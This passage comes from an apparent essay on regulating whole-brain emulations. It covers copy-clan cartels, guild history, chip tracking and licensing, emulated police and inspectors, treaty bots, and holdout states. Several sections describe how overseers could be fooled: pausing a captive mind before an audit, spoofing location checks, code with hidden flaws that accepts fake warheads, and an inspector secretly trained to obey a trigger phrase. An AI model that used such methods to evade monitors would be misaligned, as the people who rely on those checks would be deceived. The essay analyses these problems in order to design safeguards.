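| Number of clans | Lowest workable discount factor | Longest delay if money doubles monthly | Longest delay if money doubles every 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 month | 15 years |
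| 10 | 0.9 | 4.6 days | 2.3 years |
| 100 | 0.99 | 10.6 hours | 79 days |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 63 minutes | 8 days |

A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience 63 minutes as about 44 days, which may be long enough to notice and answer a rival's price cut. The table also assumes the rent stays constant. If the rent grew as fast as invested money, the growth would cancel the discounting, and the clans could take much longer to respond.

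Copies may also be easier to trust, or at least to predict. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a population of identically motivated minds would provide a lot of data on how those minds behave. If ten thousand negotiators started from the same saved state have all kept their promises, a rival clan has good evidence that the next one will too.

Secret copies make cheating harder to detect. Suppose ten clans have 25,000 places each, and one of them runs another 2,500 copies on a private computer. The wage falls from $20 to $19.90. The cheat gains about $22,000 a year and each of the others loses about $2,500. A small drop in demand could easily cause the same fall, so if the others start a price war every time the wage falls this much, they will often punish clans that have done nothing wrong.

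Human cartels have found ways to reduce cheating by their members. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had convicted since 1990. Many members exchanged sales figures or divided customers by territory. Clans could similarly assign each trade or city to one clan. A third of the cartels compensated members whose sales fell short of their agreed share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse.

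Cartel members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding. Emulations already living on $10 a year with no savings would be in much the same position, so a cartel of clans would have a better chance if it formed before wages fell.

### New entrants and the life of a cartel

The condition on the discount factor leaves out anyone who never joined the agreement. Levenstein and Suslow's survey ranks new competitors and bargaining disputes as the most frequent causes of cartel failure. Chinese producers increased their share of the vitamin B6 market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the cartel's members gave up in 1994.

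A new clan could expand much faster than a vitamin factory. If it started with one trained copy, doubled daily and could rent the hardware, it would have more than 250,000 copies after 18 days. The cartel could invite the newcomer to join, but each clan's share would shrink and the discount factor needed to sustain the cartel would rise. Hanson considers a thousand scanned people enough for strong competition, and with that many, the cartel would probably have to deal with newcomers continually.

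Even so, human cartels are less fragile than many economists once assumed. The studies in the 2006 survey found average lifetimes between 3.7 and 10 years, but many cartels collapse within a year, many others last five to ten years, and a few last for decades. The longest average was for Japanese export cartels that were legal and had the government's active support. The 81 international cartels in the later study lasted a mean of 8.1 years and a median of 7. They had 7.4 members on average and usually operated in industries where four firms held most of the market. Antitrust action ended almost four fifths of them, and only six broke up mainly because of cheating.

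These figures probably overstate how long cartels last, because authorities are less likely to discover one that fails quickly. It is also unclear how to apply the figures to emulations. If a cartel lasts until its members quarrel, seven years at human speed corresponds to about two and a half days for minds that run a thousand times faster. If it lasts until outsiders can build computers, it might last for months.

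### What guilds needed from the state

Guilds are a closer parallel to clans, because they restricted the number of workers as well as the price of their work. A craft guild held the exclusive right to practise an occupation in a town and controlled who could join. In seventeenth-century Paris, a city of half a million people, the clockmakers allowed at most 72 masters (Ogilvie, *The Economics of Guilds*).

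Guild membership was valuable. *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness* (Ogilvie 2020) draws on a database of 17,384 observations from 23 European societies. In a sample of 1,102 guilds, the average fee for becoming a master was 276 days of a labourer's wages. People would hardly have paid that much unless membership raised their incomes, though the fee does not show by how much.

Guilds existed for almost nine centuries, until governments abolished the last of them in 1883. Ogilvie attributes their long survival largely to the state. Guild members shared their monopoly profits with rulers, who enforced guild privileges in return. In 1669, a town court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter about a year of a maidservant's wages because he had a female servant weave, against his guild's rules. Courts also punished outsiders who worked without membership and customers who bought from them.

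Guilds weakened where governments gave them less help. After 1500, much of the industry in England and the Low Countries moved to the countryside, where no single town could enforce its rules, and urban guilds lost ground to rural workers. Elsewhere in Europe, guilds persuaded governments to protect them from the same competition, and many survived into the nineteenth century. Unlike a guild, a clan can withhold the scan that its members come from. But to stop other clans from learning tax law, it would need an ally that runs the courts or controls the hardware.

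Modern occupational licensing also depends on the state, which forbids people to practise a trade without a licence. The historian Jan de Vries, reviewing Ogilvie's book, asks whether any American profession or industry does not try to keep newcomers out. De Vries (2019), in *The European Guilds*, accepts that guilds harmed Europe's economies but doubts that anyone has shown they did more harm than ordinary favour-seeking. Ogilvie found that countries with weak guilds grew faster, but de Vries calls it premature to conclude that weak guilds caused the growth, since north-western Europe differed from the rest in many other ways.

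### Outsiders and regulators

A $20 wage costs employers and customers the same whether a clan or a legal cap produces it, and it destroys a quarter of the total surplus either way. But if one clan holds the monopoly, all 250,000 places go to copies of one person, and equally capable members of other clans get none. Guilds were exclusive too, though less so. Ogilvie found that guild masters in 47 towns made up 36 per cent of household heads and 8 per cent of inhabitants. Fewer than 1 per cent of guilds admitted women as masters, and masters' sons paid 43 per cent of the fee charged to other local applicants.

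The clan keeps the scarcity rent, which is an advantage over permits that an employer or investor might own. But its members may not benefit. Shulman expects a superorganism to spend its profits on experiments or other projects, so it could earn $20 for each copy and still spend only the running cost on each one. He also expects such clans to outbid more self-interested emulations for hardware in an unregulated market. The clans best able to limit their copying might therefore be those least interested in music or leisure, in which case their success would not slow value erosion.

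These groups could also be hard to govern. Bostrom and Shulman warn that technology that helps small groups coordinate could help firms form cartels and resist the wider coordination needed to regulate them. An organisation of selfless copies spread across several countries might survive action by any one government, and its members might not fear punishment, even deletion. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties may have to target the group's aims or whoever created it. They add that better coordination at the top could instead give governments more power to control cartels.

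In *Cooperate or Specialize*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects societies of emulations to be wary of clans that cooperate too closely. Modern institutions already give up the advantages of strong family clans because they gain more from flexibility and specialisation. He thinks clans of copies could harm firms, cities and nations even more than family clans do.

Antitrust authorities have had some success by offering immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. This might work between clans, whose interests differ, but probably not within a superorganism. Offering immunity can also fail to expose the most successful agreements. Levenstein and Suslow describe how the chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already under indictment for fixing vitamin prices, gave evidence about a cartel in methionine, a feed additive, that had largely stopped affecting prices. The company did not mention its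 cartel in another chemical, methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

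## Controlling copying through hardware

Copy limits, wage floors and creation deposits all fail if employers can run copies in secret. A government would have trouble finding every file that holds a mind, because anyone can duplicate a file, encrypt it and send it abroad. But a mind has to run to earn anything for its owner, and it can run only on physical machines, which inspectors can count.

Bostrom and Shulman argue that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a digital mind, including privately owned computers. Someone could create, imprison, mistreat or kill a mind inside a single machine without anyone noticing, so they think digital minds may need an equivalent of child protection services. Minimum wages and safety rules would also have to apply inside computers if most people lived and worked there. How intrusive this oversight would be depends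 on how small a machine can house a mind.

### How much hardware one mind needs

In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing power a human emulation would need. The amount depends on how much biological detail the emulation has to reproduce, which nobody yet knows. AI Impacts (2015) lists the roadmap's estimates for the three levels of detail that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered most plausible: 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ operations per second. The lowest is for simulating the brain as a network of cells that send one another electrical pulses, called spikes. The middle one is for dividing each cell into small compartments and simulating the electrical activity in each. The highest is for simulating the chemistry of each compartment as well.

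An emulation's computing needs can be measured in Nvidia H100s, chips introduced in 2022 and widely used for AI. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) puts the theoretical peak of a cluster of 100,000 H100s at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 10¹⁵ per chip. At that rate, one emulation running at human speed would need 1,000 chips if it required 10¹⁸ operations per second, 10 million if it required 10²², and 10 billion if it required 10²⁵. Newer chips are a few times faster, but no chip sustains its peak speed in practice.

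Zanichelli and colleagues made their own estimates for two fairly simple models, one with basic spiking cells and one with five compartments per cell. They conclude that emulating a human brain would take a large cluster, but no larger than the biggest AI clusters. That suggests at most about 100,000 H100s. However, neither model includes the long-term changes in connections between cells that let a brain form new memories, so an emulated lawyer built this way could not remember a new client. Zanichelli and colleagues call the true requirement radically uncertain.

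The lower figures in circulation measure something else. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the physical limits of computation, uses 10¹⁶ operations per second for a brain, equivalent to ten H100s, as a unit of comparison. It does not claim that so little computing would reproduce a mind.

Memory may be a tighter constraint than speed. The roadmap's estimate for the spiking model is about 8,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it would take 100,000 of them to hold the mind, although 1,000 would be fast enough to run it. The American supercomputer El Capitan can perform 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is enough for the lowest estimate, but its 5,400 terabytes of fast memory are about a third less than the model needs. An owner who ran a mind at a thousandth of human speed would need only one chip's worth of processing but just as much memory.

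### How progress makes hidden copies smaller

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of memory, has grown only 1.6 times. If an emulation needs n chips today and speed keeps tripling, a single chip will be enough after

2 × ln n ÷ ln 3 years

| Level of detail | H100s needed for speed | Years until one chip is enough | Years if memory bandwidth sets the pace |
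|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking cells | 1,000 | 13 | 29 |
| Electrical compartments | 10 million | 29 | 69 |
| Chemistry | 10 billion | 42 | 98 |

Such trends may not last for decades, but even a few more years of them would matter. On the lowest estimate, a full-speed emulation would need 1,000 H100s today, so a law requiring a licence for every site with at least that many would cover it. If chip performance tripled every two years, 37 of the latest chips would be enough after six years.

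Better software could reduce the number of chips needed much faster. Most simulations update every cell and connection about every tenth of a millisecond. An event-driven simulation updates them only when a spike arrives, which can reduce the computation roughly a hundredfold, enough to cut 1,000 chips to ten. The reduction is smaller for detailed cell models, which change continuously, and for densely connected networks with a lot of activity.

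Hardware controls are hardest to enforce when computing is cheap, which is also when emulations can depress wages and need protection. Suppose it costs $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year, to rent an H100. An emulation that needs 1,000 of them costs $17.5 million a year, and few employers would copy a lawyer at that price. For the running cost to fall to the $10 a year of the worked example, computing has to become 1.75 million times cheaper, and by then the money that rents one chip today would run 1,750 minds. Higher estimates of the computing an emulation needs only postpone this.

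### Why AI policy turned to chips

The idea of governing software through hardware comes from AI policy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Large AI systems are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published file is almost impossible to withdraw. Chips are also easy to count, and their speed is easy to measure.

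The supply chain is unusually concentrated as well. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia, which designs chips, has more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. A government that could influence these three firms would have a lot of control over who gets computing power.

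Most of this reasoning applies to emulations too. A thousand people can hold copies of the same mind file but cannot all run it on the same chip at once. A control system would have to track chips from the factory to the data centre, find out what they were running, and guard the files, and it could fail at any of these stages.

### Tracking production and ownership

The first step is to record every chip as it leaves the factory. This is feasible while a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips. However, it misses chips already sold, and it works only if officials know which hardware to record. Emulations might run best on neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's event-driven signalling. Intel's Hala Point system has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, about 1 per cent as many as a human brain. A register of AI chips would leave such machines out unless officials kept updating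 the types of hardware it covers.

Chip production might not stay concentrated. If chip output doubled every month, as the whole economy might in Hanson's forecast, inspectors who started with one factory could have thousands to inspect within a year.

Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry that would record each chip's owner and every later sale. It would not show who was using a chip. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes how some Chinese AI companies, unable to buy the best American chips, rent them in foreign data centres. A proposed US law, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate this. An owner of captive minds could rent hardware in the same way, and the data centre's operator might not know that a customer's file was a person.

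### Checking where chips are

Location checks are the part of the system closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from diverting exported AI chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply: facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips.

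A signal can give location because nothing travels faster than light. If a trusted server sends a chip a message and the reply arrives after t seconds, then

distance ≤ speed of light × t ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a signal within two milliseconds, it is within 300 kilometres of the sender. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip and uses it to reply from another machine near the sender.

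The industry has disagreed about whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could make tracking work. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The company later announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its own tracking technology.

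By November 2026 the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Congress was still considering it in early December (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

The bill's text allows weak enforcement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes a version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the government up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips and accepts "periodic" audits as one such mechanism. Rehman objects that unless audits are random or at very short notice, owners will move the evidence before the auditors arrive. The objection is stronger for emulations, because while a smuggler has to move racks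 of machines, someone holding a captive mind only has to pause it and start a harmless program.

Smugglers have had some success in evading the existing export rules, but how much is unclear. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, the charges are only allegations, and prosecutions don't measure undetected smuggling. At $40,000 per H100, servers included, $2.5 billion would buy 62,500 chips. These would be fast enough to run 62 minds on the lowest estimate, but their combined built-in memory could not hold even one.

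Location checks were designed to show that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country, so they would not reveal a captive mind running in a registered building in an approved one.

### Licensing large sites

A government could require a licence for any site above a certain size and inspect the licensed sites. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. But a thousand H100s draw less than one megawatt, not counting cooling and other equipment, so if the lowest estimate of the computing power an emulation needs is right, one could run in a much smaller building even on today's hardware.

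Owners could also try to divide one emulation between several unlicensed sites. This is difficult at human speed. If the parts of a simulation have to exchange data every tenth of a millisecond, they cannot be more than 30 kilometres apart, because light travels no farther in that time. A slower mind could be spread more widely, and at a thousandth of human speed its parts could be on different continents.

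Another proposal would build the limit into the chips. A chip could communicate at full speed with a fixed group of others but only slowly with any chip outside the group. Sastry and colleagues discuss this as a way to prevent large training clusters without banning the chips. If running an emulation at human speed took 1,000 chips, a group of 256 would be too small. But if chip speeds kept tripling every two years, 256 new chips would be enough after about two and a half years. Shrinking the groups to compensate would interfere with more of the ordinary work that people do on clusters.

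### Verifying what chips run

Even if a regulator knows where the chips are, a licensed owner could lie about how they are used. Sastry and colleagues describe chips with a small extra processor that holds a digital certificate from a regulator. The processor could confirm remotely that the chip was operating within the rules. If the certificate expired or the owner broke the rules, the chip would slow down or stop. The chip could also keep a log of its work for the regulator to check later, while protecting the owner's secrets.

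A regulator may only need to know how many operations a job used to control AI training, but to control emulations it has to know whether the job is a person. A neuroscientist's simulation of brain tissue, a licensed emulation and a captive one might perform very similar calculations. An owner could also disguise a mind as something else, and Bostrom and Shulman note that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. They suggest using a digital mind as an inspector that would forget everything it sees except crimes.

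Counting operations would not reliably measure a mind's runtime. If a mind needs 10¹⁸ operations per subjective second, a subjective year takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If its owner switched to software that needed a hundredth as many, the chip's meter would record about four days for each year the mind experienced.

A zero-knowledge proof can sometimes show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Rival countries could use such proofs to show that they were keeping an agreement without exposing military or commercial secrets. Sastry and colleagues think the idea deserves more research, and they regard remote enforcement as justified only if the expected harm is extremely high. A country might be able to prove that a job stayed below a certain size, but proving that no job anywhere in the country contained a mind would be much harder, because the proof would have to cover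 every computer, including undeclared ones.

If a regulator switched off a chip because its owner was breaking the law, this would also stop the mind running on it, even though that mind was the victim. The chip would have to save the mind's state before shutting down, and someone would have to find other hardware to run the mind.

### Guarding brain scans

Controls on the files could support the controls on the chips. A mind file might stay encrypted and open only on licensed hardware, much as a film service keeps subscribers from copying its films. The size of the files would also make theft harder at first. A file of 8,000 terabytes would fill more than 250 hard disks of 30 terabytes each, or take about a week to send at 100 gigabits a second, and a security team might notice either.

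Hardware controls have to work every time, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy made from a stolen file. Bostrom and Shulman compare the piracy of digital minds to kidnapping and human trafficking. Every legal employer who runs a copy is another possible source of a leak, so a clan of copies that sells its labour widely is harder to protect than one that keeps its files in a single vault.

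A government could also license the scanners. Mapping a brain is still a large industrial project. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that having people proofread the map of one mouse brain could cost $1 billion, although a new AI system reportedly speeds up the work 84-fold. Licensing would limit how many different people become emulations, but not how many copies anyone could make of them.

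### Watching training and watching copies

Rules for AI training and limits on copying can both be enforced through hardware, but they require detecting very different things. Training one of the most advanced AI models takes tens of thousands of chips. A single copy of a finished model needs relatively little computing, which makes it "extremely difficult to detect" where it is running. Sastry and colleagues recommend controls on training partly because controls on use are so easy to evade. A limit on emulations is a control on use, so it faces the detection problem that their proposal was designed to avoid.

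Progress also affects the two kinds of rule differently. Each year it takes less computing to train a model of any given ability, but developers use the savings to build more capable models, and the most advanced models have needed more and more computing. A regulator who cares mainly about the most advanced models can therefore keep watching the largest clusters. Human brains do not grow in the same way, so the hardware needed to emulate one can only shrink once engineers know how to do it.

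Inspecting each of 140 large data centres monthly would take 1,680 visits a year. If minds could run on 10 million smaller machines, inspecting a random 10 per cent of them each year would take a million visits.

How much hidden copying matters depends on the purpose of the limit. Suppose the cap is 250,000 copies and employers hide another 25,000. The wage falls from $20 to $19.07, so the cap still works quite well as a way to raise pay. But if the cap is meant to prevent captivity, it has failed to protect up to 25,000 victims. Policing large sites might be enough to support wages, because hiding enough workers to move the market would take a great deal of hardware, but it would do very little for a captive held on a single machine.

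### What the controls would cost

Most of the people who paid for such a system would have nothing to do with emulations. In the worked example, the 250,000 copies under the cap spend $2.5 million a year on hardware and receive $2.5 million a year in scarcity rent. If they use a tenth of all computing, total spending on hardware is $25 million a year. If security features and inspections add 10 per cent to the price of hardware, the controls cost $2.5 million a year, as much as the entire scarcity rent, and other users pay nine tenths of that cost.

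Requiring licences for small machines would also harm the economy indirectly, because many new businesses could no longer use computers without asking permission. Sastry and colleagues cite research that puts the digital economy at 10 per cent of US output, and they acknowledge that it grew partly because people had this freedom.

The threat to privacy would be greater still. People use computers for medical records, political organising and love letters, so anyone who could inspect all computing could see most of their lives. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend that governments exempt small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI. Governments could enforce a limit on hidden copies within that exemption only while emulations needed large clusters. Once an emulation could run on a single computer, they would have to inspect private computers or accept that they could not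 find every captive copy.

Control of the chips would also be a dangerous power. Sastry and colleagues warn that officials could use it to suppress dissent, that companies could capture the regulator, and that hackers could seize a remote off switch. The danger would be greater for emulated dissidents than for biological ones, because an emulated mind stops thinking when it loses access to computers. For risky training, Sastry and colleagues describe requiring cryptographic signatures from several parties before a job can start, like the locks on nuclear weapons that take more than one person to open. Shutting down a chip running a mind could require several signatures too, but any party whose signature was necessary could also block the rescue of a captive mind.

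## Inspectors and police made of copies

A government can use a register of chips to learn where minds might be running, but someone still has to inspect the machines. Human officials would be too slow. If emulations run at a thousand times human speed, an investigation that takes a human detective a week lasts 19 years for the suspect and for any captive waiting to be found. There would also be too few human officials, since an employer can double a workforce in a day.

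Shulman suspects that regulations on emulations would be hard to enforce without police who were emulations themselves. These police could run as fast as the emulations they watched, and the government could copy them as quickly as employers copied workers. Because the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, supervising a fast emulation for one subjective year would cost no more than supervising a slow one for one subjective year.

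Emulated inspectors could also make mass inspections affordable. If an emulated inspector needed one subjective hour per machine, checking a million machines would take 114 subjective years and cost about $1,140. This estimate excludes the expense of connecting the inspector to each machine, and it covers only machines that the government knows about and can enter.

### A police force from one saved mind

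In Shulman's design, recruiters start with one promising emulation. They give its copies psychological tests, put them in staged situations and observe their software directly to learn what they are loyal to. Once satisfied, the recruiters save the mind's state and staff the force with copies of it. Like the members of a superorganism, the officers accept being regularly replaced by fresh copies of the saved state, so that their values do not drift.

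Recruiters could test such an officer far more thoroughly than a human one. They could offer bribes to 10,000 copies, varying the offer each time, and each copy would believe the offer was its first. If all of them refused, the recruiters could be 95 per cent confident that the officer would accept fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar offers, but they would learn little about kinds of offer they had not thought of.

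Criminals could use the same method. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies would let attackers experiment until they found a psychological weakness, then exploit it in an entire clan. Anyone who stole one officer's file could rehearse a lie on it thousands of times. Regularly replacing officers makes this worse, because a new officer does not remember the trick that fooled its predecessor and may fall for it again.

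Officers could leave notes for their successors, but the notes would keep getting longer. If reading them took one hour of an eight-hour shift, an eighth of the force's runtime would be spent reading. The notes could also pass on the grievances that replacement was supposed to erase. The government could instead retrain the mind from time to time, test it again and save a new state, though its values could change with each retraining.

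Hanson objected on Overcoming Bias that constantly restarted minds lose what they learn. This problem is especially serious for police, because their opponents keep learning. The officers' outlook would also go out of date. A population running at a thousand times human speed would live through a thousand years of change in the first calendar year after the recruiters saved the file.

The force might also break the labour laws it enforced. A rule that gave even short-lived copies their share of leisure could raise the cost of a year of police work from $10 to $15. The government could exempt its own officers, but private employers would probably ask for the same exemption.

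### Joint teams from rival groups

Two states that distrust each other would not accept inspectors loyal to only one of them. Shulman therefore proposes joint teams, with copies from each side's lineage. Each team would run inside an open-source program that protected the members from tampering, and all members would see the same incoming information. Each member would have its own way of alerting the outside world, so a cover-up would require every member to stay silent.

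Each state would also worry that the inspectors might be spies. To address this, Shulman proposes keeping the team's messages short and public and regularly returning its members to their saved states. Short messages protect large secrets well. At 100 characters a day, smuggling out an 8,000-terabyte mind file would take more than 200 billion years. But an encryption key could fit in a single message, so it would be safer to let the team choose only between two fixed messages, "breach" and "no breach".

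Mixed teams are useful because their members are unlikely to share a weakness. Suppose an offender has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting any one lineage. Three officers from the same lineage would probably all fail together, so the chance of a cover-up stays near 10 per cent. With officers from three unrelated lineages, it falls to 0.1 per cent if their weaknesses are independent.

Letting each member raise an alarm independently also produces more false alarms. If each of the three members wrongly reported a breach in 1 per cent of inspections, about 3 per cent of inspections would end in a false alarm. A hostile member could also raise a false alarm on purpose. The parties would need a second team to check the first team's reports before punishing anyone.

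### The inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that would have full access to a machine, report whether a crime was taking place there, and then discard its memory of the visit, which a human inspector cannot do. The government would learn only that one fact, and no legitimately private information would leak.

Whether an inspector can be trusted depends on who controls the computer it runs on. An owner who controlled the computer could feed the inspector false information or copy it for study. A government that controlled the computer could secretly record what the inspector saw. Bostrom and Shulman suggest publishing the inspector's source code so that all parties can check how it works. The parties would also need proof that the published program was the one running.

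Even an honest inspector would make mistakes, and innocent machines would far outnumber guilty ones. Suppose 100 of a million machines hold captives, and the inspector finds 99 per cent of the captives but wrongly accuses 0.1 per cent of innocent owners. It would report 99 real crimes and make about 1,000 false accusations. Since it would have forgotten its reasons, the accused could not question it about them. A second inspector with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would confirm 98 of the real cases and about one of the false ones, so the law should probably require inspectors from two lineages to agree before anyone lost their privacy or property.

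The method protects privacy only as well as the law does. A government that made criticism a crime could send the same inspector to every computer and receive a complete list of its critics, without reading any private messages itself.

### Treaty bots

A treaty bot would enforce an agreement as well as check compliance, which is more than an inspector would do. Bostrom and Shulman think such bots could handle agreements that depend on judgement and are hard to write into an ordinary contract. For example, two states might agree that every emulation must have a good life, and leave the bot to decide whether a particular life met the standard. For many purposes the bot would need at least human-level intelligence. It could make more deals possible, but the parties would still have to agree on terms.

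Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways that parties who distrust each other might build an inspector or police bot. They could build it together and make it transparent to both, but this fails if either party cannot spot a subtle flaw planted by the other. Alternatively, the less skilled party could design the bot and the more skilled party could inspect it. The less skilled party does not need to search for hidden functions because it wrote the code, and the more skilled party can find any that were put there. This fails if the less skilled party cannot build a capable enough bot. The more skilled party may also find an accidental flaw, say nothing and exploit it later.

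Planted flaws can be very hard to spot. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, which invited programmers to write code in the language C that looks harmless to a reader but secretly misbehaves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, helped to set that year's problem. Two imaginary states had agreed to disarm, and a program had to compare measurements of an object with those of a trusted reference warhead. To protect military secrets, the program would answer only yes or no. Contestants had to write a version that seemed to work in testing but would later accept fakes.

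The winner, Linus Åkesson, did this with short, readable code that looked harmless and failed only under conditions a cheating state could arrange. A state using such a program could get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept. NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* adds that there was no consensus on how best to develop trusted software for such inspections.

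The warhead program, like the inspector that forgets, examines secret material and releases only a short answer. This protects the secret but makes a wrong answer hard to notice.

The contest does not show how often a hidden flaw would survive determined scrutiny, because its entries had to get past only an informal review, whereas a rival state would spend months examining the code. Assadi also cites the researcher Lennart Heim's point that the winning trick might have failed in a language that allows mathematical proofs about what a program does. Even then, the parties could misread what the proof had established. And a treaty bot with human-level intelligence would be far more complicated than a short program for comparing measurements.

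*Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser, 2021) recommends building warhead inspection systems from common, intensively tested hardware and software instead of designing a unique system each time. Many independent users are more likely to find a flaw than two suspicious governments. Emulated inspectors could likewise run on a widely used platform, though one undiscovered flaw would then affect every inspector at once.

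Engineers may not understand the brain they have copied, so neither side could check an emulated treaty bot's loyalties by reading its file. Assadi makes a similar point about AI systems that resemble today's, which may understand their own code no better than we understand our brains. Each side could test its own copies of the saved mind and then check that the officer on duty came from an identical file. But these tests could miss secret training by one side that made the mind obey a certain six-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10²⁴ such phrases, and a million copies, each trying one phrase per second, would need about 32 billion years to try them all.

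In such a case, the training history matters more than the tests. This supports Bostrom and Shulman's expectation that states will find it easier to build enforcement bots for their own use, because a state can choose developers it trusts and watch them work. Rivals could try to do the same by scanning a volunteer together and jointly guarding the file from the first day.

Assadi also describes a simpler way for states to make their promises credible. They would put large sums in escrow before a treaty begins and lose the money if they broke the treaty. They would not need to build a bot that could use force, but they would still need a trusted inspector to decide whether a state had broken the treaty.

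### How much runtime enforcement would use

The cost of a police force depends mainly on how closely it watches people. If there are r inspectors per resident, all running at the residents' speed, enforcement uses this share of total runtime:

r ÷ (1 + r)

Shulman mentions the possibility of one copy for each of the other residents of a jurisdiction, or r = 1. The figures below assume 250,000 residents and inspectors who spend all their runtime working.

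| Inspectors | Share of all runtime | Time watching each resident per subjective day | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 residents | 0.1% | 86 seconds | $2,500 |
| 1 per 100 residents | 1% | 14 minutes | $25,000 |
| 1 per resident | 50% | 24 hours | $2.5 million |

At a $20 wage, one inspector per resident would cost as much as the entire scarcity rent. Joint teams of three would raise inspectors' share of runtime to 0.3 per cent, 2.9 per cent and 75 per cent respectively.

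Requiring employers to pay for a personal inspector for each worker would affect hiring and pay in the same way as a $10 tax on copies, except that the money would pay for the inspectors' hardware.

Inspectors may need supervision too. If there is one inspector for every 100 minds, including other inspectors, enforcement takes 1 per cent of runtime. If every mind needed its own inspector, each inspector would need another, without end. Joint teams avoid this because their members watch one another.

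Constant supervision would be a very wasteful way to enforce a minimum wage, since an occasional check can find a captive who has been working for months. It makes more sense for crimes that do irreversible harm within minutes. Shulman's list of uses includes enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction and rules on experiments and reproduction.

### A constitution or a tyranny

Shulman writes that the same force could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Recruiters can test for loyalty to a ruler in the same way as for loyalty to the law, and regularly replacing the copies preserves either kind of loyalty.

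Human police and soldiers limit a ruler's power because some of them may refuse an order or expose it. Suppose a ruler gives an illegal order to 1,000 officers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that none of them does is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If all 1,000 are copies of one mind in much the same situation, they will tend to make the same choice, and the chance that none exposes the order could be close to 99 per cent. Bostrom and Shulman expect that despots with such technology could be harder to overthrow and would have less need to accommodate the public or other members of the elite.

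A force of copies would also make a coup easier. Someone plotting a coup with human police has to win over many officers, but whoever could replace the saved file that officers are copied from would command a new police force at the next change of shift. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to jointly supervise and control any autonomous security force, with active measures against coups. A parliament, a court and an opposition party might each choose one lineage, keep its own copy of every officer's file, and compare the files before each shift. This would protect a constitution only while the three remained independent of one another.

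A constitution could require the legislature to approve a new saved state every few years, so that the police kept up with changes in the law and in public opinion. But once a tyrant controlled the force, its officers would enforce any decision to cancel the review.

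## Why one holdout can undo a restriction

Even a state that polices copying perfectly at home has no authority abroad. Suppose every country except one limits copying. Employers can send their workers' files to the holdout, where a year of labour costs $10 instead of $15 or $20. Production moves there first, and population follows because most residents of an emulation economy are workers. The holdout's military power grows too, since the same factories and trained minds can supply an army.

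The evidence that countries undercut one another's labour standards is mixed. Human economies grow slowly, so a country whose rules slow its growth has generations to change them, but Shulman thinks emulation economies might double within weeks. If one country allowed superorganisms while the others banned them, it could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Other states might anticipate this and drop their bans. If they kept them, that country's values would spread with its influence, possibly by force, and a large enough lead would let it disarm everyone else.

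Such a country might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines an attacker that destroys its enemy with a first strike but loses 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, which should deter them. Members of a superorganism already accept being deleted and replaced, and could rebuild their numbers on hardware made with captured resources.

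Hanson thinks excessive caution would have a similar effect. He told io9 that if most countries were slow to accept the first emulations, the few that adopted them quickly would "soon dominate the world". However, he expects competition to favour some regulations, such as intellectual property rules that encourage innovation, so a holdout gains an advantage only by refusing rules that slow growth.

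### The arithmetic of falling behind

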